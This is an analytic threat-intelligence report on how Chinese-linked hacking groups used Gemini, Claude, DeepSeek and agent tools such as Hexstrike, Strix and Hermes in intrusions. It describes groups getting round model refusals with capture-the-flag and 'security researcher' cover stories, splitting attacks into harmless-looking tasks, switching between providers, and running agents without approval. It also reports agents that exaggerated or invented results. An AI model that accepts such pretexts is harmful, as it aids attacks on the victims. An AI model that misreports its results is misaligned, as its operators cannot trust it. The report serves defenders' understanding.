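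The results are the most important item on the list. The model may only have saved UNC6508's staff time on work they could already do, such as translating documents, or it may have harmed the victims by finding passwords or research that the operators would otherwise have missed. The group may also have tried the model briefly and found it disappointing. GTIG's remark that UNC6508 "continues to research how to set up and use AI tools" fits an experiment at least as well as routine use in the group's spying.

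## Which other Chinese groups did the report describe, and how far did their agents get?

Press accounts of the September report describe four groups linked to China besides UNC6508. Two unnamed groups were working on software to automate parts of an intrusion. Basin Castle and Ravine Castle, which GTIG knows well enough to name, used AI models as assistants. Nobody has reported that any of the four ran an AI agent against a real target.

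### The framework one group tried to design with Gemini

One espionage group used Gemini to help design an automated framework for penetration testing. A penetration test is a break-in that a network's owner has agreed to, usually by hiring specialists to find weaknesses. Security companies routinely build software for this, so a request for help with it isn't suspicious in itself, but the software also works without the owner's permission. None of the accounts names the group or its usual targets.

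According to Mitchell, the framework was supposed to observe a target, reason about what to do, and carry out discovery (finding out what is on a network). Much like the agent in the forty-server example, it would have chosen each step based on the last result.

Hackers have automated their scans for decades, and GTIG, in a passage quoted by Gizmodo, calls script-based automation a long-standing "staple" of their operations. The reasoning would have been new, because a model can follow up on something unexpected, while a simple script makes the same checks in the same order whatever it finds.

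SiliconANGLE reports that the framework was meant to do port scanning, service parsing and other early intrusion work on its own. If the group planned nothing more, a finished version would have described the target in detail, but someone would still have had to break in.

The group never got that far. CyberInsider and SiliconANGLE report that GTIG saw only attempts to build the framework. Google disabled the assets connected with the project, but neither outlet says whether the work had already stalled or was going well until then.

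The failed attempt is weak evidence about what the group can do now, because GTIG may also have lost sight of the project when Google cut the group off. The group could have moved its design to another company's model or an open-weight one, or given up on building its own framework and used someone else's. By 30 October, Google was publishing advice on defending against attackers who used "ARTEX and similar agentic pentesting frameworks".

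### The CC Switch pipeline

Cybersecurity Dive reports that a separate group, which has a history of targeting governments, built an AI-assisted pipeline for exploitation and post-exploitation, the later stages of an attack. A pipeline is a chain of programs that each pass their results to the next, so this one would presumably break into a machine and then keep working inside the network.

The group used Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's Codex. It switched between them with CC Switch, a free program that lets programmers change which AI service their coding assistant uses without editing the settings by hand. CC Switch is a legitimate tool, and many programmers use it to save money or get around a service's usage limits.

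If one model refuses to write an exploit, the group can also try another, and if one company closes the group's account, work can continue on the other two. Each company sees only some of the requests, so Google might see a question about an error message and never learn that the faulty code came from Claude.

An attack framework can also have model switching built in. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* describes SecFlow, a system that divided reconnaissance, exploitation, collection and reporting among specialised AI workers. It could switch between Claude and two Chinese models, Qwen and DeepSeek, without changing the format of the tasks. CC Switch is much simpler, and a group that uses it doesn't necessarily have anything like SecFlow.

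The CC Switch pipeline may not have been an agent framework. Mitchell reports that the group had the models write exploit scripts, debug errors and create spear-phishing lures, which are deceptive messages tailored to particular people. A model can do all of this before an attack begins. The term "AI-assisted" could describe a pipeline of ordinary scripts that AI had helped to write, with no model making decisions while it ran, or one in which the group intended a model to choose each step, as in the Gemini framework.

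### Did the group use the pipeline on real victims?

None of the accounts mentions a victim, and they differ slightly on how far the work had got. Cybersecurity Dive says the group "recently built" the pipeline, while Mitchell and SecurityWeek say it was experimenting with AI development tools to build one. The group might have had a working version that it was still changing, which would fit both descriptions.

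It is unclear whether the group used the pipeline against real targets. Cybersecurity Dive includes it in a list of "campaigns" in which attackers used AI, and spear-phishing lures are normally written to be sent to someone. But the group could have written lures to test how well the models wrote them, and Cybersecurity Dive seems to use "campaigns" loosely, since its list also includes a group that asked a chatbot for translations. We can infer the group's probable targets from its history with governments, but that history doesn't show whether it had used the pipeline on them.

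GTIG's general statement on autonomy doesn't settle the question. Even SiliconANGLE's broad version of it would rule out only a pipeline that ran from start to finish by itself. It would still be consistent with a pipeline that stopped for a person to approve each step, or one in which AI wrote the scripts and a person ran them.

The public evidence suggests that the pipeline was still under construction. GTIG may know more, since it learned that the group was using Claude and Codex, whose traffic doesn't pass through Google. No account explains how it learned this. It might have found one of the group's machines exposed on the internet, or the group might have pasted its settings into Gemini when something broke.

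### Basin Castle and Ravine Castle

According to SecurityWeek, Basin Castle asked AI models to profile high-value targets, write and translate lures suited to the target's country, and write custom malware disguised to hinder analysis. It also asked for help with commands to run after breaking in. The accounts don't identify the models.

Basin Castle was previously called TEMP.Hex. Other security companies track overlapping activity as Mustang Panda, a group known mainly for spying on governments, particularly in Southeast Asia. Good translation is valuable to such a group because an official in Hanoi is more likely to open an attachment if the message is in natural Vietnamese.

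SecurityWeek reports that Ravine Castle used Gemini for an even wider range of work, including gathering intelligence, developing attack tools and running influence operations (covert attempts to sway public opinion). The group had Gemini write politically charged propaganda. It also researched how to anonymise leaked data before passing it to journalists and social media influencers.

The question about leaks is unusual for spies, who generally prefer to keep their thefts secret. But a leak can embarrass an opponent, and it does so more effectively if the documents seem to come from an insider rather than a foreign government. SecurityWeek doesn't report that Ravine Castle leaked anything. More generally, Mitchell writes that AI had made influence operators more productive at tasks like translation and inventing personas but had not yet produced a major advance.

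Sources give different earlier names for Ravine Castle. SecurityWeek identifies it as APT24, a group that researchers have linked to spying on organisations in Taiwan. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", an older industry label for skilled groups that usually work for a state.) Google's July list of new names gives the old name as UNC1088. Both could be right, because Google was combining two sets of records and the same group may have had a name in each. If Ravine Castle only partly overlaps with APT24, some of what researchers have written about APT24 may not apply to it.

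### Why this is assistance and not agency

When Basin Castle asked for help with a command, the model could suggest a correction, but an operator presumably still had to run the corrected command and decide what to do with the result.

An agent chooses the next step and carries it out itself, but in the published accounts of Basin Castle and Ravine Castle, people appear to do both.

Using AI in many stages of an attack doesn't mean that the AI is running it. In the passage quoted by Gizmodo, GTIG contrasts simple prompting with the use of AI in "multiple stages of an attack lifecycle". Yet Ravine Castle seems to have done both, prompting Gemini throughout its attacks while its operators still ran them.

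Basin Castle had no agents, but its use of AI for help with post-exploitation commands may have done more harm so far than the other two groups' efforts to build agents. People mostly need such help when they are already inside someone's network, so Basin Castle may have been using AI against real victims while the other two were still writing code. It could also have been practising on its own machines.

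### The cases in order

The table ranks the cases by how far each group had got towards running agents in live attacks. Ranking them by harm to victims would give a different order.

| Stage reached | Group | Usual targets | Models | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance | Basin Castle | Governments, particularly in Southeast Asia | Not named | Profiling, lures, malware, fixing commands |
| Assistance | Ravine Castle | Organisations in Taiwan, if it is APT24 | Gemini | Intelligence gathering, attack tools, propaganda |
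| Attempted construction | Unnamed espionage group | Not published | Gemini | Observing a target, reasoning and discovery |
| Construction, perhaps completed; no reported victims | Unnamed espionage group | Governments | Claude, Gemini and Codex | Exploitation and post-exploitation |
| Agents in live attacks | None of the Chinese groups | – | – | – |

UNC6508 is not in the table because, although its model was in real victims' clouds, nobody has shown that it was an agent. The agents behind the six-hour credential theft would belong in the bottom row, but GTIG suspects that a criminal ran them.

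The order could already be out of date, because the September report covers April to June. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, reports that by November GTIG had seen both APTs and criminals using generative AI more, including in multi-agent frameworks. This doesn't show what became of these two Chinese projects.

### From a test to a defended network

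Even if the CC Switch group had finished its pipeline, the software would have needed much more work before the group could rely on it. Developers usually test such software on practice machines they have set up themselves, so they know each machine has a flaw because they put it there. If the software crashes a machine, they restart it and try again, and nobody is watching for intruders.

A well-run government network may have no flaw that the software can exploit. Some of the machines may be decoys set up to catch intruders. A crashed server can't be quietly restarted, and the crash may lead an administrator to investigate.

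Agents also tend to do a lot of things quickly, and each of them is a chance to be noticed. Suppose that every action has a 1% chance of setting off an alarm that somebody investigates, and that these chances are independent. (The 1% is invented.) A careful person who takes 20 actions has an 18% chance of setting off at least one alarm:

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18

An agent that takes 300 actions to reach the same files has a 95% chance:

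1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

The group could tell its agent to work slowly and try fewer things, but it would lose some of the speed that makes an agent attractive.

It is also hard to tell whether the agent has succeeded. Its builders can compare its report with what they know is on a practice machine, but they can't do this in a stranger's network, and models sometimes misreport their results. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a live operation in which Claude often exaggerated its findings and occasionally made up data. An operator who must check every password and document the agent claims to have found still does much of the work by hand.

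Agents can still work against real targets, as they did for the criminal behind the six-hour theft and the Russian speakers who ran exploit_agent. Many networks are poorly defended, and an attacker who doesn't care which ones they get into can accept an agent that fails most of the time. If an agent attacks 10,000 websites and succeeds against 1% of them, it still compromises 100.

Spies usually can't work like that, because a group that wants one ministry's email gets nothing from breaking into 100 other organisations, and a clumsy attempt may warn the ministry that it is a target. A framework good enough for a thief may therefore be too unreliable for a group like the one behind the CC Switch pipeline, at least for its most important targets.

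## What had Google said before about Chinese groups using AI?

Google published four earlier reports on how state hackers used AI, the first in January 2025. At that time, Chinese groups were asking Gemini the sort of questions a network administrator might ask. By May 2026, a suspected Chinese group was running AI agents against real companies, so the practice began before the September report.

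### An administrator's questions

Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) covers the Gemini web application. GTIG used analysts and a language model to examine prompts from government-backed groups it already knew about. A Google spokesperson told TechTarget that the research took place during 2024.

GTIG found more than 20 China-backed groups using Gemini, compared with more than ten from Iran, nine from North Korea and three from Russia. The Iranian groups used it most heavily. (A similar figure in the same report is easy to confuse with the Chinese one: the government-backed groups of all nationalities came from more than 20 countries.)

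Some of the Chinese groups were researching targets, and asked about the US military and American IT companies. One request concerned the internet domains of targets, mostly government agencies, in eight countries. Other groups wanted help with scripts or an explanation of unfamiliar software.

The most worrying questions were about what to do after a break-in. One group asked how to install an Outlook add-in on every computer in a network without users noticing, and how to find the addresses its administrators were using. Google compared the Chinese groups to an IT administrator trying to save time. An administrator could have sent many of the same questions, and GTIG recognised them as suspicious mainly because it knew who was asking.

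Gemini didn't always help. One group failed to get its help taking apart Carbon Black, a security product that watches computers for signs of intruders. APT41, another Chinese group, asked for technical details of Gemini's own systems and got only public information.

Google concluded that AI helped hackers work faster and in higher volume, but saw no sign that they were developing new capabilities. It had better evidence of results for propaganda than for hacking, because it could count viewers. A pro-China influence operation called DRAGONBRIDGE had been using AI-generated newsreaders in YouTube videos since 2022, but real viewers were not noticeably more interested in the videos.

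### The hacking competition that wasn't

In November 2025 Google reported that attackers had gone beyond using AI to save time and were using "novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". The malware sent requests to an AI model as it ran and used the answers to decide what to do or to rewrite its own code.

Google linked none of the five malware families it listed to China. The best-documented one, PROMPTSTEAL, belonged to APT28, a Russian government group that used it against Ukraine. It prompted Qwen for commands to collect documents and system information, then ran whatever the model returned. Because Qwen is made by the Chinese company Alibaba, the malware could be mistaken for Chinese. Google did not identify who wrote PROMPTFLUX, which prompted Gemini for new code to get past antivirus software. Its file names suggested a criminal, and it was still being tested and could not yet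 break into anything.

The Chinese cases were less novel. One group asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system it had already compromised, and Gemini declined to give a detailed answer. When the group claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, a competition in which people practise hacking on machines set up for the purpose, Gemini gave useful help. The group then used the same excuse for many other requests, including ones about phishing and exploiting particular software. The excuse worked because real competitors ask the same things. An Iranian group similarly posed as a student working on a final project.

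A second group, which Google only suspected of being linked to China, used Gemini at several stages of an intrusion campaign. It seemed to know Windows well but needed help with cloud systems. It had access tokens for servers in Amazon's cloud and asked Gemini how to use them. This is the closest case to UNC6508's in Google's earlier reports, because the group apparently had access to somebody's cloud and was using AI to get further. But the model ran on Google's machines, where Google could see the questions. Google did not connect the group with UNC6508.

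APT41 also reappeared. In August 2025 it asked for help with disguising code and with the code of several tools, including a command-and-control system it called OSSTUN.

Google wrote that the cloud case resembled its January findings, in that AI made the group more productive but gave it no new capabilities. The claim that attackers had moved beyond productivity gains therefore rested mostly on malware not tied to this group.

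### APT31 and Hexstrike

The next report, in February 2026, covered the last three months of 2025. Google said that APT31, a Chinese group whose alleged members the United States had charged in 2024, told Gemini to act as a cybersecurity expert. The group wanted to automate vulnerability analysis and produce testing plans for specific targets in the United States.

In one case, APT31 said it was a security researcher trying out Hexstrike, free software that lets an AI model start a scan and read the results itself. Hexstrike connects the model to a collection of security tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models access to other programs.

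APT31 used Gemini to examine flaws that would let an outsider run code on a server and ways around the firewalls that protect websites. The group also asked about the results of SQL injection tests, which check whether an outsider can trick a website into passing commands to its database. If the results were genuine, somebody had already tested the targets.

Hexstrike's role is less clear. Google presents the remark about trying it out as an example of a made-up scenario, so the remark may have been partly or wholly a cover story. APT31 could have run Hexstrike against the American targets, tried it on practice machines, or only mentioned it to sound like a researcher. Google called the activity automated intelligence gathering and disabled the assets involved. It did not name the targets or report that APT31 had broken into any of them.

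Three other Chinese groups used Gemini in more familiar ways:

- UNC795 consulted it several days a week, mostly about code and technical research. It also tried to build a tool that would use AI to inspect code, which Google took as a sign of interest in agents.
- A group that was probably APT41 gave it the instructions for publicly available tools and asked how to use them.
- Basin Castle used Gemini and other AI tools to gather information on separatist organisations and on individuals, including people in Pakistan.

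Soon after Basin Castle's research, GTIG saw the group include similar Pakistani targets in a campaign. GTIG didn't see the group attack the same people it had researched, so the evidence suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. It was still better than the evidence GTIG had in January 2025, which was mostly limited to what the hackers had typed.

Google's overall judgement was still cautious. It had not seen any state hacking group achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape".

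### Agents aimed at a Japanese company

By May 2026 Google was reporting that hackers linked to China and North Korea were strongly interested in using AI to find vulnerabilities. UNC2814, the group that told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor, was looking for flaws in TP-Link routers and in software that businesses use to exchange files.

Some attackers were also experimenting with an add-on for Claude that contained more than 85,000 past vulnerabilities from WooYun, a Chinese website where researchers reported flaws between 2010 and 2016. The add-on gives a model examples of past mistakes to compare with new code. Google did not say who was trying it, and the Chinese origin of the data is only weak evidence that they were Chinese. Two other cases in the report were more striking but did not involve Chinese groups. Criminals had planned to use a zero-day exploit that Google believes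 they developed with AI, and a North Korean group had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits.

In the most important Chinese case, a suspected China-nexus group used two agent tools, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and "a prominent East Asian cybersecurity ...". Hexstrike worked with a memory system that recorded findings about the targets, so the agent could choose its next tool without waiting for a person. Strix, which divides a penetration test among several agents, looked for vulnerabilities and checked whether they were real.

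Google wrote that this combination pointed towards attacks with "minimal human oversight". The agents explored real targets, but Google did not report that the group had got into either organisation.

Even with that limitation, this group had got further than the one in the September report that failed to build a penetration testing framework with Gemini. That may be partly because it installed Hexstrike and Strix, which are available to anyone, instead of building its own framework, which would have taken much more work. Google named neither group, so they could be the same people.

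Other Chinese groups were trying to get plenty of access to commercial AI without attracting attention. UNC6201 tried to use a script that signs up for premium AI accounts and immediately cancels them. UNC5673, which overlaps with Basin Castle, used software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, so losing one account doesn't stop the work. APT27 used Gemini to help develop an application that probably manages an obfuscation network, the kind UNC6508 used to hide where its operators were.

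Google was using much stronger language by then. It described attackers' "industrial-scale application" of AI and didn't repeat its February judgement about state hackers, but it didn't announce that a Chinese group had made a breakthrough.

### What was different by September

The table follows the Chinese cases that went furthest in each report.

| Report | Task given to AI | The human's part | Where the model ran |
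|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Answering questions about targets, code and networks | Asking, then acting on the answers | Google's servers |
| November 2025 | Giving advice during an intrusion, including in the cloud | Asking, sometimes under a false pretext, then acting on the answers | Google's servers |
| February 2026 | Analysing weaknesses and planning tests of US targets | Setting the scenario; probably running the tests | Google's servers |
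| May 2026 | Exploring two organisations' systems and checking for flaws | Choosing the targets and setting up the agents, with little supervision afterwards | Not stated for the agents; commercial services in other cases |
| September 2026 | Helping to build software for several stages of an intrusion; unknown for UNC6508 | Building the software; unclear how much of an attack it would have left to people | Commercial services; victims' clouds in UNC6508's case |

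The tasks Chinese groups gave AI grew from single questions to whole stages of an attack. Most of this change had happened by May, though the unfinished Chinese pipeline described in the September report was also meant to cover exploitation and post-exploitation.

SiliconANGLE reports that, according to GTIG, the change since May was how little human involvement remained. This describes the criminal who stole thousands of credentials in six hours much better than it describes the Chinese groups. The Chinese case with the least human involvement is still the attack on the Japanese firm, from the May report, so human involvement did not fall steadily.

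None of Google's four earlier reports describes a Chinese group running a model on a victim's machines, which is the clearest difference between them and the September report.

### New behaviour or a wider view?

Google was also looking in more places. The January 2025 report was almost entirely about Gemini. By May 2026, GTIG was also drawing on Mandiant's investigations and its own research, and Google describes the September report as covering "Gemini and other non-Google tools". Some of the apparent change in Chinese groups' behaviour could therefore be due to Google seeing more of it.

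This is a particular problem when asking where a group runs its model, because Gemini's records don't show models on private machines. In January 2025 Google suggested that Russian groups might be using Gemini so little because they hosted their own models to avoid monitoring. Some Chinese groups could have been doing the same while others used Gemini. Even if UNC6508's model is the first of its kind that GTIG found, a Chinese group may have installed one earlier.

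The same goes for using several companies' models. A group that asked both Claude and Gemini for help in 2024 would have appeared in Google's research only as a Gemini user.

The early findings may also overstate the human's part, because they came from a study of the web application, where a person normally types each question. An agent framework would usually connect through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, so the study was likely to miss most automated use.

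Google could also miss agents running on a competitor's model. Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude in an espionage operation in September 2025, with agents doing much of the work. Five months later, in its February report, Google discussed hackers' interest in agents and wrote that it had "not yet seen evidence of these capabilities being used in the wild". (The remark may refer only to one tool that criminals were advertising.)

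Some of the change must be real, however. Hexstrike only became public in 2025, so no group could have used it during the period the first report covered. Requests to Gemini also became more ambitious. In 2024 Chinese groups asked it for scripts and commands, and by the second quarter of 2026 one was asking for help designing a system that would reason about a target and carry out its own reconnaissance. Google could see both kinds of request, so its wider view of other companies' tools doesn't explain the difference.

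Even this comparison is imperfect, because Google chooses which cases to publish and presumably prefers the striking ones. Gemini also improved a great deal in that time, so hackers with the same ambitions would have given it harder tasks. The reports don't show whether more Chinese groups are using AI, either. Google counted more than 20 using Gemini in its first report, but the later ones describe selected cases and give no new total.

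## What had other companies found about Chinese groups using AI agents in intrusions?

By September 2026, at least four other companies had published evidence of Chinese or Chinese-speaking hackers using AI in real intrusions. The best-known case, which Anthropic detected on its own service a year earlier, has also drawn the most criticism.

### Anthropic's GTG-1002 case

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, its AI tool for programmers, to break into organisations. Claude Code can run commands and operate other software. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and published its findings in November. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful break-ins. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous'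 AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* says the group breached at least 30 organisations, which confuses the targets with the victims.

The group built a framework around Claude Code. An operator entered a target, and the framework split the attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a server or testing a password, and assigned them to several instances of Claude. Each job looked harmless by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences, much as another Chinese group had told Gemini that it was in a hacking competition. Claude used mostly ordinary open-source hacking tools, which it accessed through MCP.

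Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work in the attacks. People chose the targets and decided when to move from reconnaissance to exploitation, whether to use stolen credentials to get further into a network, and what data to take.

In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours going through a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes. The person's share of the working time was at most about 14% in either example (10 minutes out of 70, or 20 out of 140).

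The 80–90% figure is a rough estimate that Anthropic based on the speed, number and pattern of the requests. Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, so it may have missed work that people did elsewhere. The figure also leaves out the work of building the framework. Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part of the operation and that people did it. Klein thought the attacks would have taken a team of about ten without AI, but said they were "not fully automatic" because they still needed a human operator.

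The attackers needed a human operator partly to check Claude's exaggerated findings, which included stolen credentials that didn't work and supposed discoveries that were already public.

Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them and warning the affected organisations. The group appears to have given other teams its access to some networks, which those teams could have kept using without Claude.

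Anthropic had "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets matched the likely goals of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. The overlap with known hackers is the strongest of this evidence, and nothing similar is public for UNC6508. But outsiders can't check the overlap because Anthropic didn't publish the details.

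### What the critics objected to

Many security researchers complained that they couldn't check much else either. Reports of this kind usually include indicators of compromise, traces such as server addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can look for on their own networks, but Anthropic published none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that "in terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report". A hacking specialist who goes by djnn pointed out that Anthropic hadn't named the tools or described what the group stole.

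Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. This would have helped those organisations defend themselves, but it did not help independent researchers who wanted to test Anthropic's claims. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but still wanted to know how often people had intervened, how reliable Claude's output was, and which tasks AI had really made faster.

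Anthropic published more of its evidence about other cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), two days after Google's September report. Anthropic's report includes snippets of malicious code and prompts, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. It covers activity that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so it doesn't supply the details missing from the GTG-1002 account.

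Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. The security researcher Daniel Card called the report "a marketing stunt", as heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* notes. Anthropic benefits when people worry about AI-powered attacks, because it sells AI and its report recommends AI for defence. Google has a similar interest in its own findings. These interests are a good reason to ask for evidence, but they don't show that the attacks didn't happen.

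Others doubted that AI agents could do what Anthropic described. In *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, sceptics say that agents couldn't yet complete tasks with many steps unaided and were not much better at automating attacks than decades-old hacking tools. Some of this fits Anthropic's account, in which Claude used existing tools, needed approval at important points and got into few of its targets. But the criticism is out of date as a general judgement of agents. In 2026 researchers recovered attackers' files from several intrusions in which agents had carried out long series of steps, and Google later found that exploit_agent had handled every stage of an attack.

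It was also unclear why Chinese spies would use an American company's model. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it would make more sense for a state-sponsored group to build its own, and suggested that the hackers wanted Washington to see what they could do. That motive seems unlikely, because they went to some trouble to hide their purpose from Claude. They may have thought Claude was the best model available and expected to get results before Anthropic noticed.

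### Claude Code and DeepSeek on servers in Hong Kong

In June 2026 Hunt.io, a company that searches the internet for attackers' servers, found 13 servers in Hong Kong while looking for machines connected with TencShell, malware with suspected links to China. One had an open directory, a folder that anyone on the internet could browse, containing 2,431 files. They included victims' source code, exploit scripts, copies of login pages and logs of the attackers' work, with notes in Simplified Chinese. Hunt.io published its findings in July in *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek to Target Government* (2026), along with the kind of technical indicators that critics had wanted from Anthropic.

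According to Hunt.io, the attackers divided the work between Claude Code and DeepSeek-v4-pro, a Chinese model. DeepSeek chose what to try and wrote the scripts. Claude Code ran the commands, kept track of sessions that lasted for days, and did several jobs at once. When an exploit failed, the AI reworked it for another attempt. The attackers also wrote instructions for Claude Code on making, testing and improving fake login pages.

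Hunt.io calls this a "two-model split", but Claude Code is a program that normally uses a Claude model and can be connected to others. In a separate campaign that Hunt.io described in September, the SecFlow framework had a setting that ran Claude's agent software with a model labelled DeepSeek. If the Hong Kong attackers did the same, they may not have used a Claude model, and Anthropic would have had no prompts to monitor. Hunt.io's account doesn't show whether they did, but it suggests one answer to Saade's puzzle, that a group can use an American company's software without sending its requests to that company.

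The attackers scanned more than 5,890 government machines in ten countries, and scored the results automatically. They broke into far fewer:

- **Thailand:** They got into a government administrative system and copied employees' names, national ID numbers and job titles. This system accounts for 980 of the files.
- **Afghanistan:** They compromised an application that people use to send complaints to the government. Hunt.io notes that the complaints could warn an intelligence service of growing unrest.
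- **Taiwan:** They broke into a chemical company and a maker of telecoms equipment, and scouted eight other companies, including shipping firms and drone makers. Hunt.io's summary also mentions Taiwanese government systems, but the break-ins it describes there were at companies.

In the United States, the attackers scanned two NASA machines and made unfinished copies of web pages belonging to the District of Columbia's council and a Pennsylvania county. Hunt.io found no break-ins there.

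People were still doing some of the work. Someone had entered test records in the Thai database, and the files followed several naming styles, which Hunt.io takes as a sign that multiple operators were working independently. Hunt.io gives no estimate of the AI's share of the work to compare with Anthropic's 80–90%.

The evidence linking the campaign to the Chinese state is weak. Hunt.io says that the language, the servers in Hong Kong and the choice of targets are "consistent with China-based threat actor activity", but it doesn't name a group. The attackers also targeted financial companies in Europe, Australia and Asia, and took administrators' account details from a large payment processor. Criminals have at least as much reason as spies to do that. Deepwatch, a security company that summarised the research, wrote that analysts had attributed the campaign "with high confidence" to suspected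 Chinese state-sponsored operators, although Hunt.io had not expressed that confidence.

### Agents inside government networks

Later in July, Hunt.io reported that attackers had used an agent to explore the network of Thailand's finance ministry. Its joint investigation with the journalist Bob Diachenko also began with open directories on a server in Hong Kong. The agent was Hermes, a free program from the AI company Nous Research. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026) reports that the operator turned on "YOLO mode", which lets Hermes run potentially dangerous commands without a person's approval.

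Hermes examined the ministry's machines, looked for ways to gain more control over them, and listed files that included personnel records going back to 2012. Hunt.io found no sign that the attackers copied the records out. Hunt.io says that Hermes largely drove the operation, but only five of the 585 files it recovered were records of the agent's actions. Those five show the agent exploring a network that the attackers had already entered. The other files include many scripts and exploits that a person could have run.

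Hermes could work without approval, but an operator told it to search a particular directory. The operator probably spoke Chinese. The agent's password contained a Chinese word meaning "Thunder God", and the server held a key for FOFA, a Chinese search engine for internet-connected machines. According to The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry*, the ministry hasn't acknowledged the attack.

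*Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) reports that Taiwan's digital affairs ministry confirmed overseas attacks on government agencies that combined manual work with AI agents. The ministry didn't mention China. The day before, the Israeli security company Dream had said that a team of agents stole scores of officials' passwords, took personnel records from a justice ministry and scanned a nuclear safety agency. Dream wouldn't name the government, but the Financial Times identified the agencies as Taiwanese.

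Dream recovered 1,395 files from the operation, according to SecurityBrief Asia. The files recorded 12 waves of attacks over about four days, with up to eight agents working at once. Dream judged from the language that the operator was a Chinese speaker, but it didn't link the campaign to any state or known group. It also declined to share its data with Reuters. The ministry's statement is good evidence that attackers used agents against Taiwan in July, but Blanchard and Satter don't quote it as confirming Dream's specific findings.

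It is hard to tell who employs an operator from the language they speak. CloudSEK, another security company, found a Chinese speaker who ran several AI agents to steal from cryptocurrency businesses. SecFlow's operator also spoke Chinese, but broke into the computer systems of Beijing's Fengtai district and collected government and health records. Chinese state hackers would have little obvious reason to do that.

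These cases also show that AI agents were still making the mistakes Anthropic saw in 2025. According to *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems*, one of SecFlow's AI workers reported without evidence that an exploit had succeeded. More than 27 follow-up tests failed, but SecFlow kept giving other workers jobs that assumed the exploit had worked.

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a Chinese speaker using DeepSeek through the Hermes agent. The agent found targets and started attacks by itself, but the confirmed damage came from attacks the hacker carried out by hand.

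### SilkParasite: AI in the workshop

In August 2026 the security company Bitdefender described a more careful group it calls SilkParasite. The group spied on government bodies in Central Asia using seven families of remote access tools, malware that lets an intruder control a computer from a distance. Zugec (2026), in *SilkParasite*, counts about 65 infections by the most common family, though some computers may be counted more than once.

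Two of the seven malware families were known before this investigation, and the clearest traces of AI are in two of the five new ones, though some accounts make it sound as if AI produced all seven. GoginRAT still contained test code that programmers normally remove before use, and its encryption key was just the digits and the first letters of the alphabet in order. In NodeEdgeRAT, a setting for a key still read "change_this_key". AI coding assistants often leave placeholders like these, but so do hurried programmers. Bitdefender has only medium confidence that AI helped with the malware. It was more confident about two of the group's bait documents, which looked obviously AI-generated.

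Zugec distinguishes malware that AI generates from malware that skilled people write with AI's help, and puts SilkParasite in the second category. Nothing in Bitdefender's account suggests that an agent took part in the intrusions. The security firm Volexity had relied on very different signs of AI in October 2025. According to The Stack, it concluded with high confidence that a hacking group with suspected links to China was using language models, partly because some of the group's decisions made no sense. SilkParasite made few such mistakes, so its use of AI was harder to spot.

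Bitdefender also has medium confidence that the group is linked to China. A China-based espionage group has used SpiceRAT, one of the older malware families, and some of the internet addresses belonged to China Unicom, a Chinese telecoms company. The targets fit China's growing economic interests in Central Asia. Bitdefender also charted the operators' working hours in Chinese time, but the chart covers only 37 commands and the time zone is an inference. As The Times of Central Asia points out, none of this establishes that the Chinese authorities were involved. The Record's *China's 'SilkParasite' espionage operation targeting Central Asia with AI-assisted malware* attributes the campaign to "military-grade hackers based in China", which goes further than the evidence.

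### Why varied malware makes attribution harder

Analysts often connect intrusions by finding the same code in several places, as GTIG did with INFINITERED. If UNC6508 had used a program with different code and a different way of communicating at each hospital, GTIG might have given each intrusion its own UNC number.

Few groups used to do this because somebody has to write, test and repair every program. AI reduces that work, and Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, thinks SilkParasite shows what could follow. Two of its malware families, NomadRAT and GoginRAT, have very similar designs but are written in different programming languages. Bitdefender suspects that the group gave an AI the same written specification twice. A tool that searches for shared code would find little to connect the two.

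Bitdefender could still connect the malware families because the group used one of them, DriveSilkRAT, to install the others. If each family had turned up alone in a different country, the connection would have been much harder to see. The group also ran most of its malware by placing it beside a legitimate program, which then loaded it. Many Chinese groups do this, so it suggests a link to China but doesn't identify the group responsible.

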